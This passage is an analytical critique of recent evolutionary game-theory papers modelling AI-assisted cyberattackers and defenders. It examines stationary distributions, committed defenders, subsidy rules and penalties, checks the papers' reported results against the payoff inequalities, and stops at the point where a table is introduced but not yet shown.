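The attackers respond clearly to payoffs, but the defenders hardly respond at all.

### The chain of four states

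If experiments are rare enough, each one either dies out or takes over before the next begins. The population is then nearly always in one of four uniform states, and each move between states changes only one group. In their May 2026 paper, Bashir and colleagues assume that either group is equally likely to experiment next, so they multiply each fixation probability by one half. This gives a Markov chain, a process in which the next move depends only on the present state.

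The stationary distribution is the share of time that the population spends in each state in the long run. To find it, one looks for four shares that add up to 1 and for which the flow into each state equals the flow out. Using the takeover chances above, the result is:

| State | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Attack and weak defence | 42% |
| No attack and strong defence | 40% |
| No attack and weak defence | 12% |
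| Attack and strong defence | 6% |

The population spends 40% of its time with all defenders using strong defence, although weak defence always gives them a higher payoff. This happens because how long a state lasts depends mostly on the attackers. When everyone attacks strong defenders, or nobody attacks weak ones, the attackers have a good reason to change and soon do. When everyone attacks weak defenders, or nobody attacks strong ones, the attackers are satisfied, so the population usually stays there until the defenders drift by chance from one defence to the other. This drift takes about equally long in both directions.

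The population therefore tends to cycle in one direction. Attackers give up when they face strong defence, defenders drift to weak defence, attackers return, and defenders eventually drift back to strong defence even though its payoff is slightly lower. Bashir and colleagues describe this population as converging primarily to attack and weak defence, which overstates a lead of two percentage points.

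The result also depends on the assumption that the two groups experiment equally often. If attackers experimented far more often than defenders, the population would spend 51% of its time in attack with weak defence and 46% in no attack with strong defence. If defenders experimented far more often, the population would spend no more than 31% of its time in any one state, and the most common state would be no attack with weak defence.

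When a game has two stable states, the chain can show which is more common in the long run, whatever the starting point. For the weak but fashionable defence that stops 20% of attacks, with N = 100 and β = 1, the chain spends 85% of its time in universal attack without defence and 15% in universal defence without attacks. Defence has to overcome a disadvantage of 0.08 to spread among organisations under attack, while attacks have to overcome only 0.06 to spread against defended ones.

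### How selection intensity changes the result

The strong and weak baseline gives quite different long-run shares for different values of β.

| β | No attack, strong | Attack, weak | No attack, weak | Attack, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 42% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 14% | 84% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When β is below about 0.08, the secure state is the most common. At these values the attackers already respond to payoffs, but the defenders choose almost at random and so often end up with strong defence by chance. As β rises, the defenders begin to respond to the slightly higher payoff of weak defence, and the secure state becomes rare.

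Increasing the population size has much the same effect as increasing β. With 1,000 players in each group and β = 0.1, the population spends about 85% of its time in attack and weak defence, almost the same as with 100 players and β = 1. The result depends roughly on the product Nβδ. Multiplying all payoffs by ten is equivalent to multiplying β by ten, so a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs.

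The 40% share for strong defence at β = 0.1 is therefore mainly a result of noise. It is not evidence that real firms will buy strong defence 40% of the time, or that making firms less attentive to costs would be good security policy.

Still, a low β might be realistic, because real firms see their actual results, not the average payoffs that players compare in the model. A strong defender under attack earns 0.34 if the defence holds and −0.63 if it fails. This difference of 0.97 is about 44 times the average advantage of weak defence, so a firm would learn very little from one year's results about which defence was better. A low β is a crude way to represent this uncertainty. Firms that could see sector-wide figures would learn much more, so their β would be higher and, with these payoffs, fewer of them would choose strong defence.

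### When the rare-mutation shortcut works

*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) proves that the shortcut is valid for games between separate populations. As the mutation rate approaches zero, the long-run share of time that the full process spends in each state approaches the share in the small chain. The proof builds on a result by Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof for games within a single population.

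The theorem requires that, between mutations, a behaviour nobody in a group uses stays absent, and a behaviour that some but not all members use always has a chance of spreading. The Fermi rule satisfies both conditions as long as β is finite. Logit quantal response fails the first because players can choose an option that nobody is using, so the four-state chain doesn't apply to it.

The theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't establish how rare mutations have to be in practice. Veller and Hayward give a rule of thumb based on how long a new behaviour takes to die out or take over, which is up to about N rounds if every player can revise its choice once per round. With two populations of N players, the chance that another mutation appears in that time is about 2N²μ, where μ is each player's mutation rate per round. To keep this chance below 5% when N is 100, μ has to be below 2.5 in a million.

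If each round lasted a month, the 200 players together would experiment about once every 170 years. At β = 0.1, the population would stay in attack and weak defence for more than 30,000 years on average. Veller and Hayward think a looser bound would be enough for most games, because other researchers found one for single populations. With the same 5% margin, the looser bound would allow an experiment about every eight years, but the average stay would still be around 1,500 years. The stationary distribution is therefore better for ranking outcomes than for forecasting the next decade.

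In their July 2026 paper, Bashir and colleagues defend the assumption that mutations are rare by arguing that fundamentally new AI-assisted attacks and defences appear much less often than routine interactions. But a mutation in these models can also be one clinic trying a security product that other sectors already use, and it is hard to believe that this happens only once in several years among a hundred clinics.

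A higher mutation rate, meaning that players experiment more often, can change which equilibria exist. In the model of cooperation in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), an equilibrium dominated by players who never cooperate disappears once the mutation rate rises above about 0.005.

Games that cycle are a harder case. Veller and Hayward warn that two populations might keep each other near a mixed equilibrium for so long that another mutation appears. They expect the mutation rate needed to prevent this to fall roughly as e^(−N), which for N = 100 would mean fewer than one mutation in 10^44 decisions. This limit is probably too strict for attackers and defenders who follow the Fermi rule, because they circle the mixture without being drawn to it, and chance can widen the loops until one behaviour is lost. Still, the four-state chain cannot represent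 a lasting mixture, because it leaves out every state in which members of the same group behave differently from one another.

The shortcut is more useful in larger games than in this one. With two populations of 20 players and four behaviours each, the full process has about 3 million states. Here, with 100 attackers, 100 defenders and two behaviours each, it has only 101 × 101 = 10,201, so an ordinary computer can solve it directly for any mutation rate. That would show whether the 42% and 40% still hold at more realistic mutation rates.

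Simulation is a less reliable check because it can take a very long time to reach the long-run shares. In July 2026, Bashir and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 100 players for 30,000 steps with a mutation probability of 1 in 100,000. Their description of the process implies that one player updates at each step. If so, a run contains 0.3 mutations on average, and the results would mostly show which behaviour won from the starting mixture.

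### Checking the published results for the basic game

The May 2026 paper also applies the four-state chain to the basic game. Bashir and colleagues use the baseline values b_a = 0.90, b_d = 0.79, c_a = 0.41, c_d = 0.20, w = 0.98 and p = 0.26. An attack on a defended organisation earns 0.90 × (1 − 0.26) − 0.41 = 0.256, so attackers keep attacking. An attacked organisation gains 0.26 × (0.79 + 0.98) − 0.20 = 0.260 by defending, so organisations keep defending. At N = 100 and β = 0.1, the population spends about 87% of its time in the state where all attackers attack and all organisations defend, which is also the dominant state in their figure.

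They then vary one quantity at a time and describe how attacks change. The table compares their description with the payoff inequalities while the other quantities stay at the baseline.

| Quantity | What Bashir and colleagues describe | What the inequalities imply |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness p | Attacks die out above 0.55 | Attacks stop paying above 0.54 |
| Attack benefit b_a | No attacks below 0.4, attacks dominant above 0.8 | Attacks start paying at 0.55 |
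| Attack cost c_a | Attacks collapse above 0.55 | Attacks stop paying above 0.67 |
| Breach loss w | Attacks end above 0.5 | Attacks pay at every value |
| Defence cost c_d | Attacks end below 0.2 | Attacks pay at every value |
| Defence benefit b_d | Attacks end above 0.6 | Attacks pay at every value |

The first two rows agree well. The exact threshold for effectiveness is 1 − 0.41/0.90 = 0.544, and with β = 0.1 the change around it should be gradual.

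The last three descriptions cannot be right, because w, c_d and b_d don't appear in the attacker's payoff. These parameters can affect attacks only by changing whether organisations defend, and at this baseline even universal defence is too weak to deter attackers. Two of the descriptions also conflict with the baseline, where attacks dominate even though the breach loss (0.98) and defence benefit (0.79) are well above the values at which attacks supposedly end.

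Lowering the defence cost c_d therefore does nothing to stop attacks here. Raising c_d above 0.46 would make organisations give up defence, but attackers would attack either way. The caption to the same results is more accurate than the text, since it lists only a higher attack cost and a more effective defence as ways to prevent attacks.

Bashir and colleagues also list six conditions that together make universal defence without attacks the dominant outcome: p > 0.5, w > 0.5, c_a > 0.4, c_d < 0.3, b_a < 0.6 and b_d > 0.6. These conditions are sufficient, because an attack on a defended organisation then earns less than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and costs more than 0.40, while defence is worth its cost whether or not there are attacks. But the condition on w is unnecessary, and attacks do not always return when one of the others fails.

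The text and a figure caption also disagree about the dominant state in an example with b_a = 0.24, b_d = 0.47, c_a = 0.18, c_d = 0.41, w = 0.47 and p = 0.54. The text gives it as no attack with defence, but the caption labels it (NA, ND), meaning no attack and no defence. The text is right, because an attacker loses 0.07 by attacking a defended organisation, and an organisation gains 0.06 by defending when there are no attacks and 0.10 when it is attacked. At β = 0.1 the population spends 41% of its time in no attack with defence and only 16% in no attack without defence. At β = 1 it spends more than 99% of its time in no attack with defence.

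However, the text wrongly attributes the outcome to the condition p·b_d > c_d, which this example fails, since 0.54 × 0.47 = 0.25 is less than 0.41. The correct conditions are that attacking a defended organisation loses money and that b_d exceeds c_d. These mistakes are in the May preprint of the article that Bashir and colleagues published in *Chaos, Solitons and Fractals* in July 2026.

Their other July paper, in which every player both attacks and defends, seems to support the inequalities. It reports that c_a, b_a and p have the largest effects on the long-run outcome, while w, c_d and b_d have smaller ones. However, its printed payoff matrix contradicts the underlying formula. The matrix uses the opponent's defence where the formula uses the player's own, so players who differ only in whether they defend themselves get the same payoff against any given opponent.

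The calculations may have used the faulty printed matrix. When defence costs 0.2 and has a benefit of 1.2, the paper reports that the population ends up without attacks or defence. By the formula, defence would gain a player 0.5 per encounter even without attacks, so everyone should adopt it. The printed matrix instead gives non-defenders an advantage of about 0.005, because defenders benefit others and cannot meet themselves. Using that matrix would explain the reported outcome, and also why w, c_d and b_d appear to matter so little. The July results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of defenders' own costs and benefits.

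## Adding committed defenders and subsidies

A health ministry might order its hospitals to keep strong defence whatever it costs and whatever other organisations do. Bashir and colleagues call such players committed defenders, and give government bodies, security vendors and regulated service providers as examples. Ordinary defenders can copy them, so a few committed defenders might move a whole population out of constant attack and weak defence. A government might speed this up by paying for their tools.

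### How committed defenders change the odds

Suppose that z of the N defenders are committed, and that n of the N − z ordinary defenders currently have strong defence. At each step, one ordinary defender compares itself with a random member of the whole group, so n can rise or fall by one. The probabilities are

rise: ((N − z − n)/(N − z)) × ((n + z)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(−βδ))

fall: (n/(N − z)) × ((N − z − n)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(βδ))

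where δ is the payoff of strong defence minus that of weak defence. In the baseline, δ is −0.0221 under constant attack and −0.010 without attacks. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds of a rise:

((n + z)/n) × e^(βδ)

Without committed defenders, the first factor is 1 and only payoffs matter. With one committed defender, the factor is 2 when a single ordinary defender has strong defence, but only 1.02 when 50 do. The committed defender therefore helps most when strong defence is rare and could easily die out by chance.

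At β = 0.1 and N = 100, adding one committed defender makes strong defence much more likely to spread. When everybody attacks, the chance that it spreads from one ordinary defender to all the others rises from 0.89% to about 18.5%, and the chance of the opposite change falls from 1.11% to 0.23%. In the four-state chain, the share of time with strong defence and no attacks rises from 40% to about 98%. That is without a subsidy, which could add little more at this selection intensity.

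### Why a few matter most when selection is weak

At higher values of β, ordinary defenders who copy a committed one soon notice that weak defence pays slightly better, and many switch back. The two flows balance when (n + z)/n equals e^(βg), where g is the payoff advantage of weak defence. Counting the committed defenders themselves, the total number with strong defence is then

z / (1 − e^(−βg))

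Under constant attack, each committed defender sustains about 46 strong defenders at β = 1, five at β = 10 and 1.1 at β = 100. At β = 100, when players respond very strongly to payoffs, a committed defender adds little beyond its own strong defence.

If the formula gives a number above N, there is no balance point, and strong defence spreads until every ordinary defender has it. This happens when βg is less than ln(N/(N − z)). With one committed defender in 100, β has to be below about 0.45, and with six it has to be below 2.8.

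Biologists and physicists usually call committed players zealots. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (Nakajima and Masuda, 2015) points out that if all the zealots use the same behaviour, that behaviour always takes over a finite population eventually, however low its payoff. Ordinary players can drop the behaviour but never eliminate it, so at some point it spreads to everyone by chance, and the useful question is how long this takes.

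They find that the takeover time grows either slightly faster than the population size or exponentially with it. Whatever the payoffs, takeover is fast if selection is weak enough. In one of their examples, as in the defence game, a player's payoff doesn't depend on what others in its group do. With one zealot for every ten ordinary players, a behaviour still takes over quickly even if its fitness is up to 9% lower than the alternative's.

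The same method gives the average time for strong defence to take over in the baseline with one committed defender, constant attack and every ordinary defender starting with weak defence. If each ordinary defender reconsiders once per round, takeover takes about 340 rounds at β = 0.1 and more than a billion at β = 10. It is certain in both cases, but at β = 10 it is too slow to matter in practice.

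This also exposes a problem with the four-state chain, which Bashir and colleagues still use after adding committed defenders. Veller and Hayward's proof that the chain is valid requires an absent behaviour to stay absent until a mutation introduces it, but strong defence is never absent when there is a committed defender to copy. If mutations were rare enough, the population would spend nearly all its time with strong defence even at β = 10, because a billion rounds would be short compared with the wait for a mutation. The published frequencies for committed defenders are therefore better read as a rough guide to which way the population leans.

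### When there is a critical mass

A critical mass is a number of committed players above which the whole population suddenly changes. Committed defenders could instead increase strong defence gradually, in which case there would be no critical mass.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, looked for such jumps in three kinds of game, using the Fermi rule. They found a clear one in the stag hunt, a coordination game in which cooperating is the better choice if enough others cooperate. In one example, almost no ordinary players cooperated until zealots made up about 15% of the population, and then all of them did. In another example, weaker selection lowered the threshold from about 40% at β = 10 to about 8% at β = 1.

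In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always does better by not cooperating, zealots raised cooperation only gradually. In a third game, hawk–dove, they could reduce it, because other players did well by exploiting them. Under replicator dynamics, however, Cardillo and Masuda found a critical mass of about 30% in every type of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a critical mass also appeared when a few players had very many connections.

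The baseline model with strong and weak defence looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, since weak defence always has the higher payoff. But attackers create a jump in strong defence that would not occur with defenders alone. At β = 10 and under constant attack, seven committed defenders keep strong defence at about 35%, just below the 37% deterrence threshold, so attacks continue. An eighth raises it to about 40%, and attacks die out. This cuts the payoff advantage of weak defence from 0.022 to 0.010, and strong defence rises to about 84%.

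How firms copy could matter as much as how strongly they respond to payoffs. In *Breaking co-existence*, Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) study models in which a group's influence need not be proportional to its size. If influence grows faster than size, small groups have disproportionately little influence. For example, a firm might change its defence only when two randomly chosen firms both have the other kind. Their equation implies that, even if strong and weak defence had the same payoff, committed defenders would then have to make up more than 17% of a large population to convert everyone else.

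If a group's influence grows more slowly than its size, small groups have more influence than they would in proportion to their size. This helps a few committed defenders at first, but later it also helps the last few weak ones. Kitching and colleagues find that it can prevent full agreement even when there are zealots, and note that researchers have observed this kind of influence in experiments with people. Under the usual copying rule, influence grows in direct proportion to size.

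### The subsidy rule

Bashir and colleagues conclude that commitment alone is not enough because strong defence remains expensive. They therefore add a subsidy that pays the whole cost of strong defence, c_dH = 0.41, for every committed defender. Ordinary defenders receive nothing, but when they decide whom to copy, the model raises the payoff of strong defence for all of them by

(z/N) × c_dH

Under constant attack, weak defence leads by 0.0221. With 100 defenders, each subsidised defender reduces that gap by 0.0041, so closing it takes 0.0221/0.0041 = 5.4, which rounds up to six subsidised defenders. This matches the threshold of about six that Bashir and colleagues report. Without attacks, three would be enough.

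The formula can also be read as saying that, once everyone has strong defence, ordinary defenders in the model behave as if each had received an equal share of the subsidy. Six full subsidies cost 6 × 0.41 = 2.46 per round. Split equally among all 100 defenders, that is 0.0246 each, the same amount the rule adds to the payoff of strong defence.

Results from this rule therefore cannot establish that targeted subsidies work better than uniform ones, although Bashir and colleagues suggest this as a policy implication. Paying every defender with strong defence slightly more than 0.0221 would actually make strong defence the better choice under attack. This would cost at most about 2.21 per round, which is less than the six full subsidies. Once attacks had stopped, just over 0.01 each would be enough.

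### What imitators would have to misread

An ordinary defender that copies a subsidised one still has to pay 0.41. Its real payoff falls from 0.188 to 0.165 under constant attack, whatever the government pays others. The subsidy can influence ordinary defenders only if they mistake the benefit of free tools for the benefit of strong defence.

Firms might easily make this mistake about others. A clinic may know that a nearby hospital has good security and seems to be doing well, but not who pays for the security. But the published rule applies to switching in both directions. An ordinary firm that already pays in full for strong defence still adds (z/N) × c_dH to its own payoff before deciding whether to go back to weak defence, so it would have to be wrong about its own costs.

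The rule also understates the subsidy when strong defence is rare. If only the six committed defenders have strong defence, every strong defender an imitator can observe is subsidised, so the imitator should see an advantage from the full subsidy of 0.41, not from 6% of it. Bashir and colleagues' average is correct only when all 100 defenders have strong defence.

In a more natural version, each firm compares its own result with the other's actual result. A weak defender under attack that earns 0.188 sees a subsidised defender earning 0.575 and probably copies it. It then earns only 0.165 with strong defence, and may well switch back the next time it looks at a weak defender. The table gives the number of committed defenders needed in a group of 100 to take strong defence past the 37% deterrence threshold, on average, starting from constant attack and weak defence.

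| β | No subsidy | Subsidy, published rule | Subsidy, firms know their own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 34 | 6 | 17 |

At β = 1 the subsidy is unnecessary. At β = 10 it halves the number of committed defenders needed under either rule, a real effect even though it depends on a mistake. At β = 100, six are enough only if firms also misread their own costs. If they don't, the subsidy still halves the number, but the government has to pay for 17 defenders. The threshold of six therefore doesn't apply to subsidies in general, and is probably not a good planning figure.

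### The 10,000 random games

The table gives averages from the 10,000 random games that Bashir and colleagues drew to test their findings, with β = 1.

| Case | Strong defence | Attack attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No committed defenders | 0.583 | 0.393 | 0.134 |
| Six committed | 0.806 | 0.375 | 0.108 |
| Six committed and subsidised | 0.998 | 0.360 | 0.088 |
| All 100 committed | 1.000 | 0.362 | 0.091 |

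Six subsidised defenders appear to do as well as compulsory strong defence for everyone. Successful attacks fall by 34% compared with no committed defenders, but attempts fall by only 8%, so most of the improvement comes from stopping attacks rather than deterring them.

Two of these results are hard to reconcile with the model as printed, and the first is the jump from 0.806 to 0.998. At β = 1, six committed defenders can already make strong defence the more common outcome when its payoff is up to about 0.22 lower than that of weak defence. In the games they fail to change, the payoff gap is larger than 0.22, but the subsidy rule adds only 6% of the cost of strong defence.

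If nobody attacks and the costs and benefits of both grades are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, six committed defenders put strong defence ahead in about 75% of games. Adding the subsidy under the printed rule raises this only to about 79%. If imitators instead credited strong defence with the full subsidy, it would be ahead in every game. The reported 0.998 is much closer to the full-subsidy result, so the calculation may have credited more of the subsidy than the paper describes.

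The other puzzling result is how little the attackers respond to profit and loss. With 100 attackers and β = 1, a loss of 0.05 per attack should keep the population free of attacks more than 99% of the time once everyone has strong defence. A similar profit should keep everyone attacking. The random games should therefore have either almost constant attacks or almost none, giving a standard deviation in attack frequency of nearly 0.5, but Bashir and colleagues report 0.064. So in nearly every game, attackers attacked about a third of the time, whether or not attacking was profitable.

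Attackers would behave like this if their selection intensity were about 0.01 instead of 1. The small drop in attempts is therefore weak evidence that strong defence fails to deter attacks. In the model as printed, attacks would almost disappear in the games where attacking a strong defender loses money, and would not decrease in the others.

### Who gains from the subsidy

Bashir and colleagues also calculate welfare, each side's average long-run payoff, for the baseline. They leave out the cost of the subsidy, which the last column subtracts.

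| Case | Attackers | Defenders | Defenders, less the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No committed defenders | 0.011 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| Ten committed | −0.190 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Ten committed and subsidised | −0.191 | 0.315 | 0.274 |

The subsidy raises defenders' average welfare by 0.041, because 10 of the 100 defenders receive 0.41 each (0.10 × 0.41 = 0.041). This gain consists entirely of the government's payments, so the net gain is zero after subtracting their cost. If raising the money through taxes also has a cost, the result is a small net loss.

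Attackers' welfare moves only from −0.190 to −0.191, which confirms that the subsidy hardly changes behaviour. With ten committed defenders, nearly every defender in this calculation already has strong defence before the subsidy begins, because the others have copied the committed ones. The money therefore goes to organisations that would have used strong defence anyway.

A subsidy could still help, but only where commitment alone falls short, and these figures compare two cases in which strong defence has already spread. At β = 100, six unsubsidised committed defenders sustain about seven strong defenders in total. If subsidising those six converted the rest and ended the attacks, the average defender's payoff would rise from about 0.188 to 0.34 before counting any subsidy. For 100 defenders, that is a gain of about 15 per round, compared with a public cost of 2.46.

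Commitment itself may also help defenders more than the table suggests. The attackers' average payoff of −0.190 means they attack about 37% of the time, even though each attack on a strong defender loses them 0.508. If they stopped, as the printed model implies they should at β = 0.1 or above, defenders would earn almost 0.34 without any subsidy, instead of 0.274.

### The case for paying committed defenders

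The most persuasive reply to these objections is that commitment costs money. The model assumes that a committed defender will keep strong defence forever, with or without a subsidy, but a real hospital can run out of funds and a public agency can lose its security budget. If the subsidy is what makes ten organisations committed, their influence should also count as a benefit of the subsidy. The fair comparison is then with a population that has no committed defenders. Against that baseline, defenders' welfare rises modestly, from 0.264 to 0.274 after subtracting the subsidy, although better deterrence could make the gain larger.

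Subsidising a visible defender can also help other organisations without misleading them. Small firms may not know whether a new AI security tool works, how many false alarms it produces or whether their staff could run it. A subsidised hospital can find out and tell them. It may also train specialists who later work elsewhere, or write instructions that smaller organisations can follow. If this help made strong defence just over 5% cheaper for everyone else, strong defence would be worth its cost to them, and copying would spread it for that reason.

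This suggests that a government could require subsidised defenders to publish their costs, results and mistakes. Others can learn from a defender that does so, while one that keeps this information secret mainly gives them a misleading impression. In the published model, both kinds of defender are equally useful.

Spillovers are another reason to subsidise strong defence. Each additional strong defender lowers the average profit from attacking a random target by about 0.008, which benefits all the others. A hospital deciding for itself ignores this benefit, so too few hospitals may buy strong defence. Protection that stops infections from spreading between organisations benefits others further. But spillovers justify subsidising only organisations that would otherwise have chosen weak defence, because the rest would provide the same benefit without a subsidy.

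### Subsidising defenders who could be tipped

Researchers who studied airport and computer security after 2001 started instead with defenders whose choice depends on what others do, and asked whom a government should subsidise to get those defenders to protect themselves. Their models assume that firms calculate what is best for them, so the results don't depend on firms misjudging their situation.

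*Myopic Agents and Interdependent Security Risks* (Bier and Gupta, 2005) models two firms with connected computer systems. Each can pay to stop direct attacks, but an attack on one firm may still spread to the other. The firms differ in their discount rates, which measure how little they care about future losses. A firm close to bankruptcy, for instance, may care mostly about surviving this year.

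Suppose an unprotected firm suffers a direct attack once every ten years on average, one attack in ten spreads, a breach costs 10, and protection costs 4. Their formulas then give the following choices.

| Annual discount rate | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9% | Buys protection only if the other firm does |
| 0.9% to 12.1% | Buys protection whatever the other does |
| 12.1% to 15% | Buys protection only if the other firm does |
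| Above 15% | Never buys protection |

Although the firms in the top row care most about the future, they gain little from protection if the other firm is unprotected. Protection then only delays a breach that will eventually come through the connection, and a delay makes little difference to a very patient firm.

If one firm has a discount rate of 13% and another has a rate of 20%, neither buys protection without a subsidy. If the government gives free protection to the 13% firm, the 20% firm still doesn't buy it. If the government gives free protection to the 20% firm instead, the 13% firm buys its own. One subsidy can therefore protect both firms, but only if it goes to the 20% firm, which wouldn't buy protection even if the other firm were protected.

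*Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game* (Zhuang and Bier, 2005) extends this to any number of firms. In a group of five, for example, one firm might never buy protection, while the other four buy it once one, two, three and four others have it, respectively. If the firm that never buys is given free protection, the most willing firm buys it next, then the others in turn, until all five are protected. If the most willing firm is given free protection instead, no other firm buys it. Zhuang and Bier therefore recommend subsidizing the firms least likely to follow others, because the undecided firms will buy protection without a subsidy.

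This is nearly the reverse of subsidising committed defenders. It also calls for different accounting, and Zhuang and Bier include the government's spending in the total cost to society. If everyone would have bought protection anyway and the government pays the same price as firms, a subsidy leaves that total unchanged. A subsidy lowers the total only if it changes someone's behaviour or the government can buy protection more cheaply than firms can.

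The share of committed defenders needed can be much larger than 6%. In an example with 2,000 identical firms, the government has to protect 800 (40%) before all the others are certain to invest. The number needed depends on how strongly each firm's decision depends on the others' decisions. *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007) finds that the smallest group able to tip the others into investing is also the cheapest.

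Tipping occurs only if protection becomes worthwhile once enough others have it. *Social Reinforcement*, by Heal and Kunreuther, derives both tipping and cascades from this mutual encouragement. The strong and weak baseline has too little of it, because strong defence still has a slightly lower payoff than weak defence after attacks have stopped. A firm that calculates correctly will therefore never follow others into strong defence, and the government has to keep paying for it.

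A government needn't pay very much, though. If it offered 38 of the 100 defenders just over 0.0221 each per round to use strong defence, they would accept, and attacks would become unprofitable. This would cost about 0.84 per round in total at first and about 0.38 once attacks had stopped. The other 62 could keep weak defence and still be safe. After subtracting the subsidy, the average defender would earn about 0.346, more than the 0.34 each would earn if all had strong defence. The government would want some margin, because attacking would become slightly profitable again with only 37 strong defenders.

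If strong defence cost 0.395 instead of 0.41, the subsidy could be temporary, because a state where all firms defend strongly and nobody attacks would then be stable. Once the subsidy had led enough firms to adopt strong defence to pass the threshold, and attacks had died out, firms would have reason to keep it without the subsidy.

A government seldom knows which firms are undecided. Shen and Zou (2018), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, propose a scheme for coordination problems that lets players sort themselves. Players hold different beliefs about whether enough others will act, and in equilibrium only a small group with intermediate beliefs joins the scheme. The effect then multiplies because each player knows that others are more likely to act. Shen and Zou find that this costs less than conventional government guarantees. A similar scheme for security would offer terms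 that firms already determined to buy strong defence had no reason to accept.

### Do people follow subsidised players?

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how strong tipping is among real people. Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, put 288 people into groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, players could pay 32 units to reduce their risk of losing 100. Protection was worth its price only if at least four other group members also bought it. In some groups, two players received a discount of 22 units.

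When losses were random, players chose protection 79% of the time in the subsidised groups and 71% in the others. When players paid the expected loss instead, the figures were 74% and 64%. Total earnings, after subtracting the subsidy, were 7% higher with the subsidy in both versions. Players without a discount also expected more of the others to choose protection and were somewhat more likely to choose it themselves, although the change in their choices was only just statistically significant.

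*Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) found a weaker effect. Halving the price for all seven players raised protection by about 26 percentage points. Giving two of the seven free protection raised protection among the other five by only 6 to 9 points, and that increase may have been due to chance. The two policies bought about the same amount of protection per dollar (50 choices for the half-price offer and 52 for the free places, counting the free places themselves). Players reacted more to their own luck than to what others did. Those without protection were about 9 points more likely to buy it after a loss.

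In both experiments, one player's protection directly reduced the others' risk, so the others had a good reason to follow that player's example. Ordinary defenders in the model by Bashir and colleagues have only the misleading example of someone whose tools are free. Real firms would probably not follow that example more readily than Shafran's students followed a sound one.

Gong and colleagues also tested what happened when the subsidy ended. With random losses, the same groups kept choosing protection 79% of the time for another 20 rounds. With fixed losses, the rate fell from 74% to 68%. In a later survey, 43% of players in the fixed version saw the lower price as the only reason to choose protection, compared with 22% in the random version, where most also considered it safer. Cyberattacks are more like the random version, so a temporary subsidy might have a lasting effect if firms come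 to value the safety as well as the discount.

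## Comparing penalties for attackers with cheaper defence

In their May 2026 paper, Bashir and colleagues list among their policy implications that subsidising defenders is more effective than penalising attackers, but they didn't test this. Their model has no fines and no chance that the police will catch anyone, and their policy experiments change only the defenders' side. They came closest to testing a penalty in the basic game, where they raised the cost of attacking and reported that attacks collapsed.

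In the baseline for that test, a penalty works better than cheaper defence. An attacker earns 0.256 from attacking a defended organisation, so an average penalty slightly above that would end attacks, whereas even free defence would not.

In July 2026, Bashir and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ranked costlier attacks and more effective defence above cheaper defence, but their payoff matrix is faulty, so this is also weak evidence.

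The best argument for the May claim is practical. Attackers can operate across borders and most are never caught, as Bashir and colleagues noted in 2025. This is a good reason to expect penalties to be small on average, but it doesn't show what a penalty of a given size would achieve.

### Fines in the 2025 model

An attacker's expected fine is the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty. The 2025 model has one expected fine for successful attacks, f_s, and another for unsuccessful ones, f_u. The attacker's payoffs become

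attack on an undefended organisation: b_a − c_a − f_s

attack on a defended organisation: b_a(1 − p) − c_a − (1 − p)f_s − p·f_u

If both fines equal f, each payoff falls by f, exactly as if every attack cost f more.

Bashir and colleagues set both fines first to 0.1 and then to 0.5, and counted the stable states in their random games again.

| Expected fine | Most common stable state | Second | Third |
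|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All attack, all defend | No attack, all defend | All attack, no defence |
| 0.1 | No attack, all defend | All attack, all defend | All attack, no defence |
| 0.5 | No attack, all defend | All attack, no defence | All attack, all defend |

With a fine of 0.5, attacking a defended organisation is profitable mainly when its defence is poor, and poor defence is often not worth buying. This is probably why "all attack, all defend" drops to third place.

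Their conclusion that even a small chance of enforcement can make a large difference holds only if the penalties are severe. A victim in the model can lose at most 1. If the police catch 1% of attackers, an expected fine of 0.1 requires a penalty of 10, and an expected fine of 0.5 requires a penalty of 50.

### Both policies in the strong and weak game

In the baseline with strong and weak defence, an attacker earns 0.300 from attacking a weak defender. An expected penalty above 0.30 therefore makes every attack unprofitable, and attacks end even if nobody has strong defence. Each defender then earns 0.35, slightly more than the 0.34 they would earn if all had strong defence and nobody attacked.

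A smaller penalty f can work well alongside cheaper defence because it lowers the deterrence threshold to (0.300 − f)/0.808. With a penalty of 0.15, the threshold is 19% instead of 37%, which would halve the number of defenders a government had to pay to use strong defence. If only 20% of defenders can afford strong defence, they cannot deter attackers alone, but adding a penalty of 0.14 is enough.

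Making strong defence cheaper also ends attacks in a very large population, if its cost falls below 0.388 for every defender. In a population of 100 attackers and 100 defenders, chance also affects the outcome. The table shows the share of time during which every attacker is attacking, calculated from the four-state chain.

| Change to the baseline | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 85% |
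| Strong defence costs 0.38 instead of 0.41 | 41% | 17% |
| Expected penalty of 0.40 | 11% | Less than 1% |

At β = 0.1 the lower price hardly helps, because it makes strong defence better by only 0.008 under attack, and defenders barely respond to such a small difference. The table doesn't show which policy is better value, because the penalty is much larger than the price cut.

### The inspection-game paradox

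Penalties look much less useful in the version of the basic game where every unbreached organisation receives the benefit b_d. Attacks and defence then rise and fall in cycles, and the average attack share depends only on the defenders' payoffs.

Fining attackers has the same effect as raising the cost of attacking. Organisations cut back on defence until attacks are as common as before. If defence becomes cheaper instead, organisations are willing to buy it at a lower level of risk, so attacks settle at a lower average.

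The table gives averages over a full cycle for the earlier example, in which an attack costs 0.4 and earns 0.8 if it succeeds. It shows successful attacks as a share of all encounters.

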